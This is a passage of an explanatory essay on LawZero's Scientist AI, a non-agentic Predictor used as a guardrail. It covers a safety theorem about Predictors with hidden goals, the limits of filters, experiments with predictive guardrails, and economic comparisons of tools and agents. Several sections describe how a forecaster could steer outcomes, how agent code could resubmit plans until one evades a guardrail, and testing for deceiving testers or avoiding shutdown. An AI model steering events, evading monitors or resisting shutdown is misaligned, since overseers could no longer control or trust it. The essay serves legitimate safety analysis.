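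Consequence invariance rules out this strategy by requiring symmetric predictions. Up and down differ only in sign in the example, so an invariant Predictor must give the same probability to a rise from 5 as to a fall from −5. The steering Predictor gives 75% to a rise from 5, so it would have to give 75% to a fall from −5 as well, but its strategy requires the number to rise there. The protection is incomplete because a Predictor that always pushes the number back towards 0 also satisfies the symmetry. The requirement also applies only to the training process, so a half-trained Predictor may still break the symmetry by making lopsided mistakes.

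The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks. During training, the questions take the form "If the system gave the answer q, how probable would event Y be?", for various values of q. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately is an open problem.

### One query from start to finish

Suppose a journalist asks how likely a certain bank is to fail this year. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps follow the 2026 paper.

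The dataset contains records such as "A blogger wrote on 3 May that the bank is insolvent" and "The bank's auditor stated in March that it is solvent". Neither record settles whether the bank is insolvent, so the Explainer proposes the statement "the bank is insolvent", and the Predictor gives it a probability of 5%. The Predictor also estimates that the bank has a 60% chance of failing if it is insolvent and a 1% chance if it is not. The overall probability that the bank fails is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 4%.

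Publishing that figure could frighten depositors. Suppose publishing a probability q raises the bank's chance of failure from 0.04 to 0.04 + 0.2q. As with a published forecast about AI developers, an accurate figure must include the effect of publishing it, so q = 0.04 + 0.2q, which gives q = 0.05. When such an equation has several solutions, a forecaster with goals could pick the one that best served those goals. In Scientist AI, ordinary code outside the Predictor, called the Scaffold, chooses by a written rule that people can audit, such as taking the solution with the lowest risk of harm.

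The Scaffold then applies the guardrail. The designers have listed events that they consider harmful, and here "the bank fails" is one of them. The Predictor estimates the chance of that event if the system publishes its answer, 5%, and if it says nothing, 4%. The guardrail compares the two on the scale of log-odds:

ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.04/0.96) ≈ 0.23

If the designers set the threshold at 0.1, the system returns "noprediction" instead of the number. If they set it at 0.5, the journalist gets an answer of 5%. The mathematics doesn't determine which threshold is right, and the journalist might say that depositors deserve a warning. The rule also rests on the assumption that saying nothing is the safe choice. According to the paper, choosing a threshold needs a separate analysis when silence could do harm.

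In a starker example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

### The safety theorem

Even if the training target is honest, training might stop at a flawed Predictor that happens to be dangerous. The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the probability of this. The designers first choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount compared with a system that never answers. The theorem then says that, at every step of training,

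probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Before training, Predictors have random settings. They are grouped into bands by their score J, so that the Predictors in each band are about equally far from the honest answer. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

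The proof is short. Within each band, training multiplies the dangerous share by at most C_bad, so the share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The average over all the bands cannot be larger than that. The bound's usefulness therefore depends almost entirely on whether C_bad and R_shell are small.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm its users. To let the chatbot harm 100 people, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them, always in the dangerous direction. If each of these 10,000 errors occurred in 1% of Predictors, independently of the others, the share of Predictors that made them all would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

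The paper presents this figure as illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. In practice, they might well have a common cause. If one Predictor in 1,000 had a blind spot for slow emotional manipulation, that one fault could produce all 10,000 errors, and R_shell would be at least 0.1%. With a C_bad of 100, the theorem would then allow a 10% chance of a dangerous Predictor. According to the paper's appendix, the dangerous share could be much larger than the simple estimate if harmful errors lie in directions that the training score hardly penalises.

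C_bad should be small because of consequence invariance. Training that rewarded results in the world might select the rare Predictors that steer the world, whereas training on a fixed dataset could favour them only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something the training rewards. One suggested check for this is to compare Predictors with similar scores and see whether the signals that guide training also predict which of them are dangerous.

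Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. Testers could refute a claim that R_shell is tiny by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. A weaker result does not depend on C_bad being small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the honest posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior itself. This result does not cover a Predictor deployed before it reaches that point.

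### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem covers only the danger that a Predictor develops hidden goals or behaves as if it had them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, since a person could put an honest answer to harmful use. It also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, a Predictor that has never seen evidence of a drug's side effect will underestimate it even without a hidden goal. Nor does the theorem cover agentic systems that someone builds on top of the Predictor.

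The theorem also defines safety relative to the posterior Pₙ rather than the truth. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a Predictor that ignores it matches the posterior and counts as safe. The paper leaves interactions between several Predictors to later work, and it assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to steer the result.

Small risks may also add up. If each answer raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, each would be allowed under a threshold of 0.1. But if the effects added, 100 such answers would raise the log-odds by 5, multiplying the odds by almost 150. The authors therefore have to assume that the honest posterior would be safe over an entire period of use. They suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers.

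Another gap is that the network might contain information that never appears in any statement. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report everything it has in effect worked out "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps with whatever the system can put into words, because bad reasoning should make the system's predictions worse, but Scientist AI's designers say they have only partly solved the problem.

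### What exists by late 2026

Neither main paper reports a trained Predictor. The 2026 paper consists mostly of definitions, requirements for a future system, and arguments about what would follow if a system met them.

| Part of the design | Status in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| Contextualisation | Requirements and examples, but no finished algorithm |
| Predictor | A mathematical target, with no training results |
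| Explainer | A description of its role and of what it must include |
| Consequence-invariant training | A formal definition; the authors believe a suitable objective is possible |
| Guardrail | An exact rule, with the harmful events and thresholds left to designers |
| Safety theorem | A proof, with no measurement of R_shell or C_bad |

Some parts of the design predate the 2025 proposal, which cites several earlier training methods whose best possible solution is the correct conditional probability. This is encouraging for the Predictor, but it doesn't show that such methods would work on a dataset the size of the internet.

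The proposal was to adapt an existing frontier model into a guardrail in the short term and train a new system from scratch in the long term. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero planned to begin with open-source models and scale up through partners. The 2026 paper describes only the version trained from scratch, because a language model that has learned to imitate people might also have picked up their goals. According to the paper, adapting a language model could still provide evidence about whether the approach improves safety and reasoning.

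They also maintain that the new kind of data would keep all the information in ordinary text, so a Predictor could in principle match a language model trained with the same computing power. They have not tested this. Matching a language model matters a great deal for the programme because a guardrail that understands less than the agent it checks may miss what the agent is doing.

Fornasiere and colleagues write that the work is under way and that they are evaluating each component at increasing scales. One experimental paper on LawZero's research page tested whether existing language models, not the Predictor, can detect changes to their own internal activity. In November 2026 LawZero still wrote on that page about what it "expects" Scientist AI to do as a guardrail, and Be Giant wrote that researchers were building the system.

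### The limits of filters

A guardrail is a kind of filter, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on what filters can do. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, there can be language models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful requests from innocent ones. A related theorem applies to filters that inspect the model's answers, including some with more computing time than the model.

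They apply these results to Scientist AI. A guardrail weaker than the agent it checks cannot reliably block every harmful request. The 2025 proposal says that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, but they ask why anyone would then use the untrusted agent at all. They also ask why a trustworthy Scientist AI would need a second copy of itself as a filter.

The second copy is fairly well justified, because even a perfectly honest Predictor would give true answers to someone planning an attack. The guardrail is therefore needed against misuse, whether or not the Predictor has hidden goals. Bengio and his colleagues proposed using the guardrail on an untrusted agent partly because companies may keep building agents despite the risks. A company might also want an agent trained to do a job and a Predictor that only checks it, although the company would then have to pay for two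 very capable systems.

The impossibility result is harder to answer. It shows that models which no fast filter can police may exist, not that companies have trained any. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million in 2016. The theorems concern filters that let innocent requests through, so they don't rule out a guardrail that blocks every request of a kind that sometimes conceals harm. But such a guardrail would also block many harmless users.

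### Experiments with predictive guardrails

In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology published *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, which tested guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's next action. The predictors were ordinary language models, not Scientist AI, and in the main comparison the same model both acted and predicted.

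Four models worked as agents on digital office tasks and household tasks. In one condition they had no predictor, and in another they could choose to consult one. In the strictest condition, the guardrail checked each eligible action before the agent took it, blocked those it rated too risky and returned them to the agent for revision. This condition is the closest of the three to the guardrail in Scientist AI, and the table compares it with the condition that had no predictor. The safety score for digital tasks runs from 0 to 100, and the household figures are the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks.

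| Agent | Digital safety, no predictor | Digital safety, enforced guardrail | Household safe success, no predictor | Household safe success, enforced guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

The enforced guardrail improved safety on digital tasks for all four agents, but on household tasks it raised the rate of safe success only for Gemini. It used 6.3 times as much text per digital task as an agent without a predictor, and 3.2 times as much per household task. Merely offering the agents a predictor helped less, and on digital tasks it lowered the safety scores of Qwen and GLM.

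To find out why, the researchers had seven models predict risks in recorded runs. Several missed many more of the risky actions when they had to predict more than one step ahead, even where their overall accuracy stayed fairly high. Most actions were safe, so a model could be right most of the time and still miss many of the risky ones.

The researchers also altered the predictions given to the Qwen agent. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, the agent's safety score on digital tasks was 3.5 points higher than with the real explanations, but its task completion score fell by 10.5 points. When they reversed the predictions, the safety score rose to 90.1 and the completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that completes very little has few opportunities to break a rule, so some of the guardrail's benefit may have come from interrupting the agent rather than from accurate warnings.

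Supporters of Scientist AI can reply that unreliable prediction is the problem they are trying to solve. A well-calibrated Predictor would at least assign a high probability to harm when it could not rule harm out. But if predicting several steps ahead remains difficult, a guardrail that relies on the Predictor would have to block many actions, and the agent would complete fewer tasks.

Better predictions would not fix every problem that Zhao and colleagues found. In one test, they ran the Qwen agent's proposed actions in a separate copy of the environment and gave the guardrail the actual results. The agent's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and it still broke rules later in some tasks. Actions that are safe individually can add up to an unsafe result, which is why Bengio and his colleagues assume safety over a whole period of use.

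### Adding code that acts

In 2011, Tallinn objected that a trivial extra program would turn a powerful predictor into an agent. The objection also applies to Scientist AI. The 2025 proposal concedes this and adds that someone might turn Scientist AI into an agent unintentionally. The 2026 paper likewise states that a system containing the Predictor may be agentic even if the Predictor is not.

The safety argument for Scientist AI depends on where the agency is. In today's agents, goals may be hidden among billions of numbers that nobody can read. In a system built on the Predictor, the goals and the rules for choosing actions would be in the Scaffold, which people can inspect, and every action would have to pass the guardrail. The Scaffold could search a database or run a simulation to answer a question, but developers would judge such steps by whether they made the answer more accurate.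 Training the Predictor on the results of its actions would break consequence invariance, and the safety argument would no longer apply.

Readable code is an advantage, but it makes only part of the system readable. A program that queries the Predictor for the best way to increase a company's profits and then carries out the answer could be ten lines long. An auditor could understand every line and still not know what the system would do, because that would depend on the Predictor's answers.

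Gaps in the list of harmful events would also matter more with an agent. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm good enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think their own list can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and nothing in training pushes the Predictor to exploit its gaps. But code that keeps requesting new plans until one passes the guardrail could select plans that exploit those gaps. If the guardrail has an independent 1% chance of missing each harmful plan, and the code tries 100 such plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

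Restricting access would make such uses harder. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting public users ask only about facts, not about what an agent would do. According to the 2025 proposal, laws and treaties are needed as well as technical measures. Neither restriction would bind an organisation that had its own copy of the Predictor and wanted an agent. LawZero itself lists agentic extensions among its current research, and the 2026 paper leaves the safety case for them to future work.

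## Whether a non-agentic programme keeps the question open

The question of whether it was wise to build agents can be open in three senses. It is logically open if the facts do not entail an answer. It is practically open if people could still choose an alternative. It is open to evidence if people could still learn something that would help answer it, for instance by comparing agents with a working alternative. If a town floods a valley to make a reservoir, the reservoir's existence doesn't entail that the town chose well, so the question remains logically open. It is practically closed for anyone who wanted to keep the village in the valley. But the townspeople can still gather evidence by comparing their valley with a similar one that nobody flooded.

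The fact that developers built agents does not entail that building them was wise, so that question stays logically open with or without Scientist AI. Critics of agents can be right without offering a rival design, just as an engineer can show that a bridge is unsafe without designing a better one. A rival design matters because it affects what people can still choose and what they can find out.

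### What people could still choose

Agents already exist, but companies keep deciding whether to release more capable ones, and governments can still restrict them. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three other American proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December, so they show only that some legislators think there is still a choice to make.

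These bills don't depend on Scientist AI, but a working version would reduce the benefits lost by restricting agents. Suppose agents bring benefits worth 100 that chatbots can't. Giving up agents is then worthwhile only if their expected harm is above 100. If a predictor could supply 60 of those 100 with hardly any risk, that threshold would fall to 40. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues expressed a similar hope, that countries might find it easier to agree on global rules against the worst risks if they could get many of AI's benefits more safely.

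LawZero now has more money to build such a system. In September, Canada and Germany committed C$300 million for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). LawZero (2026) describes the amount as "up to" C$300 million. In July, LawZero (2026) also reported that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the core parts of Scientist AI at scale. But the system doesn't exist yet, so nobody can choose it, and the longer it takes to build, the more companies will have organised their work around agents.

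A finished predictor would also give people something to compare agents with. For decades, researchers studying the effects of leaded petrol on people could hardly find anyone who hadn't been exposed to it, and researchers studying agents may soon have the same problem. The comparison would mostly inform future decisions. A comparison made in 2028 can't show that developers chose badly in 2023 unless it also shows that they could have learned the same thing then.

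### Losing the prediction and keeping the recommendation

Bengio and colleagues questioned whether the path towards superintelligent agents was wise and recommended a different one, rather than basing their case on a forecast. They also wrote that people might build such agents "in spite of the risks", so pointing out that companies did doesn't refute them. They based their recommendation on the precautionary principle, under which people should evaluate a risk carefully before taking it if the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown. The spread of agents doesn't weaken that reason, but experience with agents could, if it allowed people to estimate the risk and the risk turned out to be small.

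The 2025 proposal also makes a technical claim, that scientific research doesn't need agents. Gwern had argued that an agent learns more than a tool because it can choose what to observe. In the proposal, the system considers several theories and suggests the experiment that would best distinguish between them. People run the experiment, and the system updates the theories with the results.

Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty about which is true. In experiment X, the chance of a positive result is 60% if theory A is true and 40% if theory B is. In experiment Y, the chances are 90% and 10%. On average, X removes about 0.03 bits of the uncertainty and Y about 0.53, so the system would suggest Y. A second copy of the system would check that Y isn't dangerous.

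This answers Gwern's point about learning but not his point about speed. If experiment Y means growing cells for two weeks, an hour of human review makes it 0.3% longer. If Y is a program that runs for ten seconds, the same hour makes it 361 times as long. People who work with a predictor might therefore keep up with agents in much of biology but fall far behind them in software.

Other critics propose alternatives that don't need a new method of training. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He would instead build "Tool AI" that doesn't combine all three. This category is broader than Karnofsky's. A self-driving car makes turns without anyone's approval but does only one job, so it could count as a tool for Aguirre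 and would be an agent for Karnofsky.

Aguirre mainly proposes legal caps on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI, and strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt from that liability. The caps would still apply if someone put a tool inside a loop that carries out its suggestions, which partly answers Tallinn's old objection that a trivial program can turn a predictor into an agent. Aguirre leaves open the possibility of more independent systems later, but thinks humanity should decide on them together, once people understand and can govern them.

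Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues draw a different line. Their 2025 paper argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They accept less autonomous agents, as long as people keep some control, and companies already sell many of these.

The proposals by Aguirre and by Mitchell and colleagues keep the question open in practice more immediately than Scientist AI does, because the systems they favour exist. The proposals also show that "Was it wise to build agents?" is several questions. Someone who agrees with Mitchell and colleagues could approve of a coding agent that works within fixed limits and asks before it deletes anything, while someone who agrees with Bengio might still object to how its developers trained it.

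### Guarding the agents that others build

LawZero now presents Scientist AI largely as something to use alongside agents. The 2025 proposal listed its use as a tool for scientists first, then as a guardrail for agents, and finally as a research tool for building even more capable AI safely. On its research page, LawZero now mentions guardrails and oversight for agents first. When LawZero published its safety case in July 2026, Iulian Serban, one of its directors, called the system "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". Be Giant reports that Scientist AI's "first job" will be to watch models such as Claude and Gemini and block actions that are too risky. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

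A guardrail for an agent is useful only if someone is running the agent. A critic could therefore say that LawZero has conceded the original dispute and is now arguing about oversight. A good guardrail might also help agents to spread. If it prevented half the harm from each task, and companies responded by giving agents three times as many tasks, the total harm would rise by 50%.

LawZero seems to concede even more by researching agentic extensions. At the launch, Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he hoped to use the predictor as a foundation for safe agents as well as a guardrail for agents built by others. If the programme ends by producing an agent, it is hard to describe it as an alternative to building them.

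But the guardrail was part of the plan from the start. Bengio and colleagues made it their short-term goal in 2025, to have something ready if dangerous agents arrived early. Mostly the emphasis has changed since then, and after the incidents of 2026 a guardrail may simply be what companies and governments most want to hear about.

Bengio hasn't dropped the recommendation either. In an open letter from October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he rejects the arguments that America must get ahead of China and that each company must get ahead of less responsible ones (Bengio, 2026). He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" there. Coxon said people accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. A fait accompli can therefore end a dispute even among people who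 still think the outcome may be disastrous. Bengio asks people at these companies to leave, and says LawZero lacks time and people like them.

Someone can consistently put guardrails on AI agents while opposing their development, just as a doctor can treat smokers and campaign against smoking. One system could also serve both scientific research and guardrails, because the Predictor returns a probability whoever or whatever queries it. A biologist could use it to estimate how likely a compound is to shrink a tumour, and a guardrail could use it to estimate how likely an agent's next command is to delete a hospital's records.

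This reply works only for some guardrails. A guardrail adapted from an existing language model would still have learned by imitating people, so it would reveal little about what a system without goals can do. A Predictor trained from scratch would be a real alternative. Even then, its uses as a guardrail and as a tool for scientists would compete for money and staff. A guardrail has to answer quickly and catch nearly every harmful action, whereas a scientist can wait overnight for a better hypothesis. If LawZero finished only the guardrail, people could use agents more safely but would still have no substitute for them.

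Building an agent on the Predictor would mean conceding that people want AI that acts, but not that developers were wise to train agents by imitation and reward. Supporters of such an agent could still argue that companies should have waited for agents whose goals people can read.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

How much people would lose by giving up agents is partly an economic question. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Sytsma (2025) tried to answer it by modelling two extreme futures. AI only assists people in "Tool World", while in "Agent World" AI systems can also replace workers and researchers and make more of themselves. Sytsma presents these as outer limits, not forecasts, and mentions Gwern's essay as part of the debate they are meant to inform.

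Both worlds start in 2025 with the same population, capital and technology. Output Y depends on physical capital K, technology A and the number of human workers L. In Agent World it also depends on the number of AI agents N:

Tool World: Y = Kᵅ(AL)¹⁻ᵅ

Agent World: Y = Kᵅ[A(L + ωN)]¹⁻ᵅ

Here α is 0.35, and ω is the number of human workers one agent is worth, which Sytsma sets between 1 and 10. The number of agents grows with the stock of computing hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year. Technology improves as researchers find new ideas, which gets harder over time. A tool makes a human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, whereas an agent does research itself and may be worth up to 20 people. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations up to 2045 with different values for the uncertain quantities.

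| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean size of economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's, but a few simulations with explosive growth raise that average a great deal. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only (1.046/1.020)²⁰ ≈ 1.65 times as large. In about 2% of the simulations, Tool World does slightly better.

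Tool World is hardly richer than a world without AI, largely because of the model's assumptions. Tools in the model help only researchers, so if a chatbot lets an accountant work twice as fast, output does not directly rise. A researcher with the best possible tool counts as only 1.9 researchers without one. Sytsma also describes Tool World's systems as narrow and specialised, whereas Bengio wants Scientist AI to be general and to speed up science dramatically. The model is therefore weak evidence about what a world with Scientist AI would be like.

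Agent World makes much more favourable assumptions. It assumes that the agents have been made safe, that they can replace people perfectly in any job, and that the economy adjusts without friction. The model leaves out disasters, unemployment, inequality and rivalry between countries, and it has no explicit limit on energy. Sytsma acknowledges all this and treats the result as an upper bound on the economic gains, to be weighed against risks outside the model.

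Even so, the estimated economic cost of choosing tools is fairly low. Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for the output lost through 2045. The required amount is lower for more risk-averse planners, because much of Agent World's advantage comes from a few simulations with exceptionally high output. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times 2025 GDP.

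If we add a possible disaster to the model, the choice between the two worlds depends heavily on the planner's attitude to risk. The least cautious planner that Sytsma considers values an outcome by the square root of output, and finds Agent World as good as a Tool World with 23% more output. Suppose agents also bring a probability p of an immediate disaster that leaves no output. This planner would then find the two worlds equally good if (1 − p)√1.23 = 1, which makes p about 10%. A planner who values output by its logarithm would refuse any such risk, because the logarithm falls without limit as output approaches zero.

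Bengio comes close to the second planner's position when he writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, this standard would rule out Scientist AI too, because its safety theorem limits the chance of a dangerous Predictor but does not reduce it to zero.

### What a fair comparison would measure

Suppose LawZero finishes Scientist AI and hardly anyone uses it in place of agents. Companies might have turned it down because agents were faster, because they had already reorganised their work around agents, or because most of the harm it avoids would have fallen on people outside them. They would have had these reasons whether or not building agents was wise, so the low uptake should barely change anyone's mind about whether it was. Developers' decisions to build agents under competitive pressure are weak evidence for the same reason.

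A small budget could also make the product worse. Bengio puts the Canadian and German commitment at more than $200 million. At the rate reported in August, Anthropic takes in that much in little more than a day. Commercial success would also be hard to interpret if most customers bought the system as a guardrail for agents, because sales would then grow as agents spread.

A technical failure would be more informative. If LawZero had the same resources as its rivals and its Predictor were still worse than agents for choosing experiments, giving up agents would hold back research more than Bengio hopes. That would strengthen the case for having built agents, although it wouldn't show that they were safe.

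A fair comparison would give each design the same computing power, the same data and equally skilled staff. One group of people could work with a predictor, another with agents, and another with agents behind a guardrail. They would do both laboratory work and software, since human review costs so much more time in software. Independent researchers would count the finished tasks, the hours that people spent, and any harm to users or outsiders, including near misses. They would have to count the mistakes that people make with a predictor's answers as well. With invented numbers, a month's results might look like this:

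| | Finished tasks | Harmful incidents | Incidents per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a predictor | 3,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Agents | 10,000 | 40 | 4 |
| Agents with a guardrail | 7,000 | 14 | 2 |

In this example, the guardrail halves the rate of incidents. Compared with the predictor, agents with a guardrail finish 4,000 more tasks and cause 11 more incidents. People who accept every number in the table could still disagree, but they would know that they disagree about whether the extra work is worth the extra harm.

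The rarest harms would not show up in such a trial. If none of an agent's 10,000 tasks ended in disaster, researchers could be 95% confident only that the risk was below about 3 in 10,000 per task. At a million tasks a day, that would allow up to about 300 disasters a day. To learn about rarer disasters, researchers would have to look for early signs, for example by giving both kinds of system chances to deceive their testers or avoid being switched off, and recording how often each kind does so.
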